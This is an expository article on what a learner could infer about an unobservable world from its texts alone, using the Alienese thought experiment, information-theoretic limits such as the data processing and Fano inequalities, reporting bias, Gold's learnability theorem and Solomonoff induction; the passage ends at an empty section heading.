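# Inferring a distant world from its texts alone

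## The question and the steps it involves

Inferring a world from its texts is the problem of a learner that has a large body of writing (the corpus) from a place it cannot observe (the source world). The learner has only the corpus, with no pictures, no dictionary and nobody to ask. It may be a scholar, an institute of scholars or a computer program. If it learned to read the corpus, it could find some of what it wants to know about the source world stated there. It is harder to infer hidden facts, which no text in the corpus states, and laws of nature that the writers never knew. Philosophers of language and decipherers of ancient scripts worked on parts of this problem long before computers could do useful work with text. Language models have made the problem practical. They are programs that learn from enormous quantities of writing to predict how a text continues, and the early ones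 learned from almost nothing but writing.

### The Alienese message

cubefox (2024) posed the problem as a story in *cubefox's Shortform* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Astronomers detect a binary radio signal from a star system many light years away. The signal contains a text dump about as large as the training text of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, written entirely in an unknown language, Alienese.

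Until recently there seemed to be only two ways to learn an unknown language. A child hears words while seeing and handling the things that the speakers talk about. A scholar works from a language already known, as scholars of Egyptian did with the Greek on the Rosetta Stone. The astronomers can do neither. Language models, however, learn English from raw text, though they need far more of it than a child does, and cubefox asks whether the same method would work here. The proposal is to train one model on English and Alienese together, then give it a document with a heading that describes the contents as accurate translations into English, followed by a passage of Alienese, and let the model continue. Nobody knows whether the continuation would be a translation, and there is no bilingual speaker to check it. The experiment is hard to reproduce with human languages, since any large collection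 of English and Chinese text contains many bilingual documents and dictionaries, and no filter reliably catches them all.

The astronomers already know arithmetic and chemistry, which are the same on the other planet, so an Alienese table of the elements should have a familiar shape. But they know nothing about local things such as the planet's fruit. A corpus of textbooks would therefore give them a much better start than a corpus of recipes and love letters, even a longer one.

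### Six steps that can fail separately

Translation is only part of what the astronomers would want. The whole task breaks into steps:

1. recognising the signal as text;
2. predicting the text, that is, judging from one stretch of it what probably comes next;
3. understanding it, at least to the point of knowing what follows from a sentence and what contradicts it;
4. tying its words to things, which philosophers call fixing their reference;
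5. inferring hidden facts about the source world;
6. inferring laws that the writers did not know.

To find hints that the signal contains a message, one could search it for something like a character encoding, and then for Zipf's law, the pattern in which a language's second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. These hints are not proof. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) built a string of English words by drawing each one at random at its normal frequency. A long enough string built this way would match the word frequencies of English without containing a message.

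The same paper shows that prediction comes in degrees, and that the lower degrees require no grasp of the subject. Shannon drew each word based only on how often it follows the word before it, and the output included the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he judged not at all unreasonable. Today's models take account of thousands of words where Shannon's procedure used one, so the example is not an argument against them.

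A reader can understand something of a sentence without knowing what its words refer to. The schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham invented an example: "The gostak distims the doshes." Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that a reader who takes this for English can conclude that doshes are countable and that a gostak can distim them. Whole paragraphs of such statements could be coherent, and the reader would still not know what a gostak is.

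Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then gave language models ordinary passages in which random nonsense words had replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words. One was a sports report from the day of the test, too recent to be in any training text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed it as a story about a football player with 88 receptions for 884 yards and a one-year deal worth $12 million. The numbers had been left unchanged, which helped. But the model named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. OpenAI's o3 reconstructed another passage, a question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, as a question about the seasoning MSG. When the experimenters restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a nearly faithful version, with smoked beef instead of bacon. So the pattern of a text can be enough to identify the kind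 of situation it describes but not the particular things in it, and one known word can make those much easier to identify.

Alienese would be much harder, because the scrambled passages kept English word order, English endings and little words such as "the" and "but", and the models had already read a vast amount of ordinary English. People have also long disputed whether grasping the relations among words counts as understanding. The thought experiments in that dispute include an octopus on an undersea cable and a reader shut in a Thai library.

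Even someone who reads the texts perfectly has more to infer. A fluent reader of Alienese could study an entire law code and not know whether anybody obeyed it. A learner can also be good at inferring hidden facts without finding the general law behind them. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses from recurring cycles but had no theory of gravitation. Getting from their tables to that theory takes a different kind of inference, closer to trying to infer gravity from a falling apple.

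### What the texts state, imply and never touch

Suppose an Alienese harbour log records that a ship waited for the evening tide. The log states that the ship waited, and it implies that there is a sea and a body heavy and near enough to raise tides in it, either a moon or the star itself, though the clerk had no reason to mention either the sea or the body. It has no bearing on whether the number of pebbles on the harbour floor was odd or even. We have to consider the whole corpus, however, because a fact that one page doesn't address may be covered in another, such as a dredging contract.

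Writing leaves out most of what happens. In *Language and Thought*, an essay on what language models reveal about language, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) observes that *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of very poor video take about 2.5. A message that somebody has stolen a bicycle omits the thief's face and how the thief broke the lock. Rothschild considers such omissions a strength of language, because the missing detail would swamp any attempt at inference. For someone trying to rebuild a world from its texts, they are both a help and a hindrance. Details that nobody cared about may be gone for good, but the things writers omit because everybody knows them tend to leave traces throughout the corpus, as the tide does in the harbour log.

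We can define exactly what it means for a difference between possible worlds to never touch the text. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines, for each possible state of the world and each stretch of text, the probabilities of every possible next piece of text. If two states give the same probabilities after every stretch of text, a learner cannot tell them apart from text alone. Possible worlds that differ only in this way are text-equivalent worlds. More text of the same kind does not help the learner choose between them, because both worlds would have produced it equally often.

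Hidden facts also differ in how well they can be inferred from other facts. A regular fact follows from patterns in other facts, or is at least likely given those patterns. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts systematic and gives the example that 572 is less than 120,523. Even if that comparison never appears in the corpus, a learner that has worked out how numerals are ordered can infer it.

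An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, has no such pattern behind it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In their mathematical analysis, the correct answer to each such question is random and independent of the others, so knowing a million birthdays doesn't help the learner predict another. Some arbitrary facts, such as Einstein's birthday, appear in many texts, but if the corpus omits one, the learner can't infer it. Whether a fact is arbitrary in this sense can also depend on what else the corpus contains. If a letter mentions a birthday party on the eve of the harvest feast, and other texts say when the feast falls, the learner can infer the date.

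### Prediction, information and prior

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In training, it receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Rothschild's example is "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", after which "dog" should get a high probability. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the model to make that token a little more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model predicts a token, appends it and predicts again.

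Prediction of this kind can pick up something about meaning because the contexts in which a word occurs characterise it, so words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris put this idea forward in 1954, and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) traces its history. If two Alienese words both turn up as things that people pour, boil and spill, they probably both refer to liquids or something similar. Modern systems store each word as a long list of numbers, arranged so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. But "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts despite their opposite meanings, and a newcomer can't learn what any word stands for just from its similarity to other words.

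Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity can take several values with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the values. Suppose the astronomers think the aliens' planet has one, two, three or four moons, each with probability 1/4. Then the entropy is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find out how many moons there are.

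The same measure applies to text. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.8 bits per character, but printed English carries only about 1, according to Shannon's later experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a passage. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) got a consistent figure from a language model in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. The rest is redundancy, which makes prediction possible. Training a language model amounts to making it good at Shannon's guessing game, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) remark in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Shannon thought the benefit of earlier text levelled off after about 100 characters, but Scheibner and colleagues found that language models' predictions of web text were still improving at around 10,000. Some of this long-range dependence must come from the state of affairs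 that the text describes, but some comes just from the way people organise stories and articles. Zhong and colleagues argue that this organisation accounts for much of the redundancy, so good prediction is weaker evidence of knowledge about a world than it may seem.

Information in this technical sense is also different from meaning. A string of random characters, for example, has the highest possible entropy but isn't about anything. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver explained in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that, as a result, a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry equal amounts of information.

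What matters for the astronomers is how much the texts reduce their uncertainty about the source world. That quantity is the mutual information. Write W for the feature of the world in question and T for the texts; then

I(W; T) = H(W) − H(W | T),

where H(W) is the entropy of W before reading and H(W | T) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Imagine that Alienese has one noun ending for one or two things and another for three or more, that the astronomers have worked this out, and that the corpus often mentions the moons. Whichever ending they find, two equally likely numbers remain. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so the texts carry 1 bit about the number of moons. For a stranger's birthday, with 365 dates about equally likely, the entropy is roughly 8.5 bits, and if no text bears on the matter all 8.5 remain.

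The 2 bits at the start came from assuming that every number of moons was equally likely. Such a starting assumption is called a prior. A second team, with a different theory of how planets form, might begin with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for one to four moons, which gives 1.75 bits. If both teams then find the ending for one or two, the first team will think one moon and two are equally likely, while the second will think one moon is twice as likely as two. They disagree even though they have read the same corpus and made no mistakes. More text may bring their estimates closer, but only if it helps distinguish one moon from two.

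### Why today's models are an imperfect test

The strongest models' answers to questions about the world do not measure what text alone can teach, because these models have learned from more than text. Many have also trained on images. After the first stage of training, developers train them further on people's judgements of their answers and on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Cheng and Cotterell note that human feedback adds a signal about successful communication that raw text does not contain. Rothschild suspects that GPT-4's powers of inference do not come from next-token prediction alone.

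A model's failures are also hard to interpret. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training the model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. It was less well calibrated after the second stage. They also argue that common tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". A finished model's confident wrong answer may therefore result from its later training, and the text it learned from may have supported a more careful answer.

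The other problem is leakage, which occurs when the training text contains an answer that a test assumes is absent. A model asked what happens when someone lets go of a cup may have read the answer many times. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas ran into this problem with *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure game that uses an invented vocabulary. Players have compiled dictionaries of the game's language, so models with web access could look words up. Without web access, the models failed completely at translation until they had played the game. After about ten minutes of play, one had worked out that a "dape" is a command. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" was an even worse test, because the models could identify it when BLANK replaced nearly every word.

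Researchers can test a model on texts newer than the model, as with the sports report, but this only ensures that it has not seen that particular text. It had still been trained on many other football stories. A stricter method is to train a model on text that the researchers have chosen themselves. Scheibner and colleagues did this with one of their four models and could watch it slowly learn to use distant context. It had at least a hundred times less training text than the models from large laboratories, and it predicted less well. Models whose training text is fully known are mostly small, while the most capable ones come from companies that do not publish their training data.

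## How much about a world its texts can carry

A badly trained model may miss much of what its corpus contains. But even perfect training can't get more about the source world out of a corpus than the corpus holds. To see why, follow the route by which a fact reaches the learner:

source world → corpus → what the learner computes → the learner's answer

Writers record some of what happens in the source world. The learner turns these records into a form it can use, such as a card index or the internal activity of a language model. If the learner has no other access to the source world, everything it ends up with depends on that world only through the corpus.

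### Processing cannot add information

Let W be the feature of the world in question and T the texts, as before, and let Z be whatever the learner computes from T. The data processing inequality is then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; T).

The proof is short. We can split up the information that T and Z together carry about W in either order:

I(W; T) + I(W; Z | T) = I(W; Z) + I(W; T | Z).

The term I(W; Z | T) is the information about W that Z adds for someone who already has the texts. It is zero because the learner computed Z from the texts alone. That leaves I(W; Z) = I(W; T) − I(W; T | Z). The last term is the information about W that the learner lost from the texts, and it can't be negative.

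In the moons example, the noun endings carried 1 bit about the number of moons. If nothing else in the corpus bears on that number, a translation of the corpus carries at most 1 bit about it, and so does any model trained on the corpus alone. In the extreme case of text-equivalent worlds, the texts carry no information about which world is real.

The inequality limits information, but processing can still make information much easier to use. A century of tide tables contains the length of the moon's orbit, but finding it takes a calculation. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) give an example with a game they invented, in which two players take turns doubling or halving the numbers in a row. A language model translated the written rules into a working simulator, and a simple learning program practised in it. The program then played against GPT-4o,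 DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. These models had only the written rules and a description of the board. The program won about 79 per cent of the games and the language models about 11 per cent. The written rules described the game completely, so the language models had the information they needed but lacked the skill to use it.

The inequality also assumes that the texts are the learner's only source. The astronomers, for instance, knew chemistry before they read the texts. Likewise, a model trained on both English and Alienese could learn the weight of a carbon atom on the other planet from the English texts alone.

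Much of the information about a world is lost when writers put it into words. Alaswad and colleagues say that language tends to omit exact quantities, simultaneous events, and private experiences. This describes stories better than technical writing, since an engineering manual gives distances and forces to several digits.

### What one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell apply the inequality to a speaker and a listener. The speaker intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U in a context C, which includes everything else the two share, from who they are to what they have just said. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can work out who they mean. For example, after dinner together, one friend asks the other the Mandarin equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" The listener knows the missing word is "you", but a reader who has only the sentence can't be sure.

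The reader's uncertainty about the meaning has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about an utterance's meaning that remains for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is how much knowing the context would reduce the uncertainty of a reader who has only the text. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is small, because people generally understand each other. If the reader has 2 bits of uncertainty and the listener has 0.1, the missing context accounts for the other 1.9 bits.

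To turn bits into a limit on accuracy, they use Fano's inequality. Suppose there are k possible meanings and the learner's guess is wrong with probability e. Somebody who knows the right answer could first tell the learner whether the guess was correct. This message carries H₂(e) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities e and 1 − e. If the guess was wrong, a second message must pick out one of the k − 1 other meanings, which takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. The two messages together remove all of the learner's uncertainty, so it can't have been greater than what they carry on average. By the data processing inequality, a learner working from the utterance has at least H(M | U) bits of uncertainty, and therefore

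H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

If there are ten possible meanings and 2 bits of uncertainty, the error rate e of any decoder (any method of getting from the utterance to the meaning) must satisfy H₂(e) + e log₂ 9 ≥ 2, where log₂ 9 is about 3.17. At e = 0.34 the two terms are about 0.92 and 1.08, which add up to 2. A smaller e gives a smaller sum, so no decoder can be right more than about 66 per cent of the time.

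Even the best decoder may be much less than 66 per cent accurate. It reaches that figure only if one meaning always has a 66 per cent probability and the other nine share the rest equally. If the 2 bits come from four equally likely meanings, the best possible accuracy is 25 per cent.

Cheng and Cotterell's first experiment used artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten symbols each had a fixed meaning, while the meaning of the other five depended entirely on the context. The experimenters controlled how much an utterance revealed by changing how often each kind of symbol occurred. When 40 per cent of utterances use a fixed symbol, about 2 bits of uncertainty about the meaning remain on average, and a decoder without the context can be right at most 46 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6/10). Small neural networks trained on six such languages always scored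 below the limit for their language, and their accuracy rose as the utterances became more informative. The limit is a theorem, so a score above it would have indicated a mistake in the experiment.

For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 short Mandarin television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3 per cent of cases. They ran a random sample of 50,000 through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), three trained on text alone and three on both text and images. They trained probes to read the intended pronoun off the models' internal activity. The models did little better than a simple baseline, which repeats the pronoun if there is one, otherwise guesses "I", and has an accuracy of 0.85. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling on accuracy as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

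Cheng and Cotterell conclude that the subtitle carries little information about a dropped pronoun, and suggest that viewers get it from the picture and the social situation. The models' scores support this, but the estimated ceiling is less certain. It is based on a count of thirteen possible forms, twelve pronouns and the dropped one, so it appears to ignore the other words in each subtitle. Those words might help show who is meant, in which case the true ceiling is higher.

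Some meanings vary continuously, as colours do. In a colour-naming game, a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one of them so that a partner can pick it out. "Darkish red" may be enough for a partner who can see the chips, but it covers many shades for a reader who can't. Because the words don't determine an exact shade, Cheng and Cotterell count an answer as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the true colour. They then place as many points as they can in the space of colours, each at least twice that distance from the others. An accurate enough answer always identifies the right point, so the task becomes a multiple-choice question to which Fano's inequality applies. They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the partner chose the right chip. For a distance of 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1, the ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and every model scored below it. The ceiling was estimated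 using another trained classifier, so the estimate is too low if that classifier failed to extract some of the information in the descriptions.

### Combining many reports

The ceiling limits how well a model can recover what one speaker meant by one utterance, however much text the model has trained on. Readers of a whole corpus, such as the astronomers, usually want to know about the world, and thousands of utterances may bear on the same fact. Much of what Cheng and Cotterell call context may also be in the corpus. For example, the context of a subtitle includes earlier lines of dialogue, which may show who the speaker is talking to. The ceiling is also a different kind of limit from E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on learning a grammar from examples and from William Merrill and colleagues' proofs about what a learner can compute.

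For a corpus, the relevant uncertainty is H(W | T), where T includes every text. Suppose thousands of Alienese harbour logs record the depth of water over the bar at the harbour mouth. Each reading is the true depth plus an error, typically about 100 centimetres. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the sum of N readings has variance Nσ², and their average has variance Nσ²/N² = σ²/N. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√N, so a hundred times as many readings make the average ten times as accurate.

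Now suppose that every clerk uses the same kind of sounding line, which has stretched and makes each reading 30 centimetres too shallow. This bias, b, is the same in every reading, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The typical error becomes √(b² + σ²/N):

| Number of readings | Independent errors only | With the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cm | 104 cm |
| 100 | 10 cm | 32 cm |
| 10,000 | 1 cm | 30 cm |

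Copying also makes a corpus less informative than its size suggests. If the 10,000 entries are copies of 100 soundings, each copied equally often, averaging them leaves the same independent error as averaging the 100 soundings, 10 centimetres. To find the bias, the learner needs a text that doesn't share it. If the bar is 10 metres down and the logs average 9.7, a letter about a ship that drew 9.9 metres and crossed without touching would show that something was wrong with the logs.

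Language models can combine reports in a similar way without being told to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, but only when they chose the most probable move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would choose is often better than a particular player's move. When the models chose moves in proportion to their probabilities, they reproduced the blunders too. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

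This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the games together contained more information about good moves than any one player's games did. But the vote only works if the players make different errors, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) specifies that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with consistent ones by training models on text that contained each mathematical problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in this text would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 per cent, with the rest spread over all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. Three smaller models showed no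 preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the correct ones got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

The advantage of truth over random error was therefore modest. Krestnikov also found that the usual test, which compares the correct solution with only one wrong one, had exaggerated this advantage three- to fourfold. A consistent error does not always do as well as the truth. In another experiment, where a false rule spoiled only the first multiplication, the correct solution scored 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. Still, if every Alienese physician blamed the same harmless insect for a fever, counting their opinions would not expose the mistake, though case records from islands without the insect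 might.

### What writers leave out

One bias affects nearly all writing: people seldom mention what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the resulting mismatch between text and world reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. People's eyes came up about 390 times as often as their spleens. They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006:

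| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes that year, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. The comparison is rough because the text isn't limited to one year or one country, but that can't explain such a large mismatch.

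Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. Writers leave out what readers can supply for themselves, as the philosopher Paul Grice had observed of conversation, and they choose subjects that interest people. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. A program that treats such texts as representative of the world can draw badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had only been told about famous people from that time.

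More text of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured the effect in image captions, where the photograph shows what the writer left out. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of about two billion captions from the web describe where one thing is in relation to another. They also tested 32 versions of a model that matches images with captions. Larger models and more captions brought no improvement on questions about position or about before and after, and very little on negation. Counting improved, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't solve the problem. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and some commercial models of the time did well on position, though their makers haven't published the training data.

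Asking writers for specific details did help. When people captioned 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, 2 per cent of the captions contained a negation and 2 per cent a relation in time. When people were asked for such details, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent. The astronomers can't instruct anyone, but a large enough corpus may include texts whose writers were asked for details by someone else. Witnesses answer questions in court, and a warehouse inventory has to give numbers. Gordon and Van Durme's accident statistics came from a government publication, which is also text. They note that reporting bias differs between genres, so a learner can use one genre to correct another.

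### Learning from silence

An omission can itself be evidence if the learner knows what the writers would normally mention. Suppose the astronomers think there is an even chance that an earthquake struck an Alienese city in a certain year, and that the city's chroniclers record 90 per cent of earthquakes and never invent one. The chronicle for that year mentions none. The probability of an earthquake falls to

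(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

If chroniclers record only 1 per cent of light showers, their silence about a certain day lowers the probability that one fell from 0.5 to just under 0.5. The learner has to estimate the recording rates to calculate this, perhaps by comparing the chronicle with the city's accounts for repairs.

Ordinary facts also show up in sentences about something else. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include "Both my legs hurt", from which a reader can infer that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that they normally sleep at least daily. Somebody who writes that a glass fell but didn't break expected it to break. Gordon and Van Durme also describe work at Oregon State University on facts that writers mention only when unexpected. We might call somebody an Egyptian-born Canadian, but we seldom add that a Canadian was born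 in Canada. A learner that has noticed this habit can infer that a Canadian whose birthplace isn't mentioned was born in Canada.

Text-only language models seem to learn something about the colours of objects. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a huge collection of books. The small text-only models of the time matched the colours in text more closely than they matched people's judgements of objects' colours. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger text-only models on 198 objects that each have one typical colour. Choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer for 44 per cent of the objects. After five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was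 right for 82 per cent and the largest version of Google's PaLM for 81 per cent.

Those models may have learned that writers specify a colour when it is unusual. Liu and colleagues also allow for simpler explanations, such as the typical colour appearing in longer passages that a count of neighbouring words misses. Either way, the texts carried more information about colour than the raw counts indicated.

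Events are harder to learn about from text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that reporting bias makes it difficult for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because people write so much about the unlikely ones. Models did give low probability to impossible events, which hardly appear in text. But a learner couldn't tell from rarity alone whether something never happens or is too ordinary to mention. The learner would have to look for indirect traces, such as frequent mentions in Alienese novels of people holding their breath or running out of it.

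## What an ideal learner could infer, and from how little data

Suppose the astronomers had unlimited time and computing power and never made a mistake. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked how well such an ideal learner could identify an unknown language from its sentences alone. Gold's learner has a list of candidate languages, each of which is a set of sentences. It receives sentences of the true language one at a time. After each one, it guesses which candidate is the true language. Nobody corrects it or shows it an ungrammatical sentence. An adversary chooses the order of the sentences but must eventually include every one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

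Gold found that success is often impossible. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), the result is that no learner can succeed on every language in a list that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

A small example shows why. Suppose the first candidate language allows at most one "very" before "cold", the second allows at most two, and so on, while a last candidate allows any number. The adversary repeats "cold" and "very cold" until the learner guesses the first language. A learner that never guesses it fails, because it may be the true one. Once the learner guesses it, the adversary adds "very very cold", waits for the learner to guess the second language, and continues in the same way. A learner that keeps up changes its guess forever, so it never settles on the last language, even though the adversary eventually shows every sentence in it.

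If a learner guesses a language that contains every real sentence and some others too, no sentence it reads can show that the guess is wrong. Many cognitive scientists concluded that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most candidate languages, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows. Such knowledge might be of little use for learning Alienese, because it concerns human languages.

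### Producing sentences and using their frequencies

Producing new sentences is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but asked the learner only to produce correct sentences it hadn't seen. They proved that one algorithm can eventually do this for any list of infinite languages, provided it can check whether a sentence belongs to a candidate language. The algorithm keeps narrowing the set from which it draws its sentences, so it may end up using only a small part of the language. A program might therefore write flawless Alienese without identifying which sentences Alienese allows.

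Gold's adversary is also unrealistic, since people don't choose their sentences to mislead a learner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, one containing all strings of letters and the other only those of even length. If an adversary chooses the strings, no fixed number of even-length strings is enough to tell which language is the true one. But if the strings are drawn independently at random, and half of those drawn from the larger language have odd length, then the larger language would produce twenty even-length strings in a row with a probability of only about one in a million. The absence of odd-length strings is then evidence for the smaller language, like the chronicler's silence about an earthquake.

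In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010) built on this idea and claimed that if sentences are independent draws from any probability distribution a computer can calculate, a learner will almost surely settle on exactly that distribution. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) disproved this in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, showing that no algorithm can do it even for tosses of a biased coin, if the bias may be any computable number. In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) proved a narrower version that covers, for example, every coin whose bias is a fraction such as 1/2 or 3/4.

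The correction makes little difference to the astronomers, because a good approximation would be enough for them, and observed frequencies approach the true probabilities whether or not anyone can name the exact number. They would also never know that they had finished. *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* (Vitányi and Chater, 2012), an earlier version of the work, points out that a learner can hold the right answer for ever without knowing that it is right.

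Hsu and colleagues also estimated how much text a learner needs for particular rules. English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store", and parents rarely explain the difference. In their method the learner looks for the grammar that minimises

length of the grammar + length of the text when encoded with that grammar,

both in bits. A grammar that forbids "gonna the store" is longer, but it encodes the text more briefly, because it spends no bits on recording that "going to the store" wasn't contracted. If the extra rule took 60 bits and saved half a bit at each relevant occurrence, it would pay for itself after 120 occurrences. For 17 rules of this sort, their estimates ranged from a few years' exposure to more than a human lifetime. The absolute figures depend on an assumption about the size of the child's grammar, so they are better for comparing rules with one another.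 A corpus as large as GPT-4's would in any case contain far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the preference for short descriptions to its limit. Solomonoff's learner considers every computer program that might be producing the text, and works as follows:

1. Choose a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Consider every program that reads the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next bit.
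2. Give a program of length ℓ bits the starting weight 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. When the next bit arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit.
4. To predict the following bit, average the programs' probabilities in proportion to their weights.

Suppose one program is 100 bits long and another is 103. The shorter one starts with 8 times the weight of the longer one. If the longer program gives each new sentence twice the probability that the shorter one does, their weights are equal after three sentences, and after ten the longer program has 128 times the weight of the shorter one.

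This learner predicts almost as well as one that knew the true process from the start. Suppose the true process is one of the programs, with length ℓ, and gives the whole text T the probability μ(T). The learner's own probability for the text, M(T), is a weighted average that includes this program, so M(T) ≥ 2^−ℓ μ(T). Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M(T)) − log₂(1/μ(T)) ≤ ℓ.

The left-hand side is the number of extra bits that the learner would need to encode the text because it didn't know the true process. It never exceeds ℓ, however long the text is. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the errors in the predictions themselves. If m is the learner's probability that the next bit is a 1, and p is the true probability, then the sum of (m − p)² over all predictions has an expected value of at most

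(ln 2 / 2) × ℓ ≈ 0.35 ℓ.

For a program of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 3,500. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the learner can expect to make no more than about 350,000 errors of that size, even in a corpus of a trillion bits.

The program for a civilisation's writings would be far longer than 10,000 bits, though it wouldn't have to specify every detail of history because it can leave some events to chance. Its length also depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages limits how much their program lengths can differ, but when there is little data, that difference can determine which hypothesis ranks first. No computer can carry out the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will run for ever without giving an answer.

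### Worlds that predict the same text

The bound guarantees good predictions of text, but text-equivalent worlds yield the same predictions. For example, two programs might simulate the source world in full detail and differ only in whether a distant moon has a certain crater, which no writer ever sees and which affects nothing that anyone writes. Each sentence has the same probability under both programs, so step 3 always multiplies their weights by the same number. If the program with the crater is three bits longer, the odds against the crater start at 8 to 1 and stay there however much text the learner reads. The learner's belief about the crater therefore comes entirely from its prior.

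If the crater made even a slight difference to the text, a long corpus could settle the question. Suppose the true program needs, on average, a thousandth of a bit less than the false one to encode each sentence. Over a billion sentences it would save a million bits, far more than the false program's starting advantage of three bits.

The astronomers also have only one corpus, from one history. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a machine that tosses a coin and then either prints zeros for ever or behaves like some other machine. If the output isn't all zeros, the coin-tossing machine explains it almost as well as the other machine does. Similarly, a complete record of Alienese history might not show whether the civilisation had been lucky to survive its first thousand years. The learner could judge this only by comparing that history with other cases, such as islands whose people died out.

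### A small language with an unanswerable question

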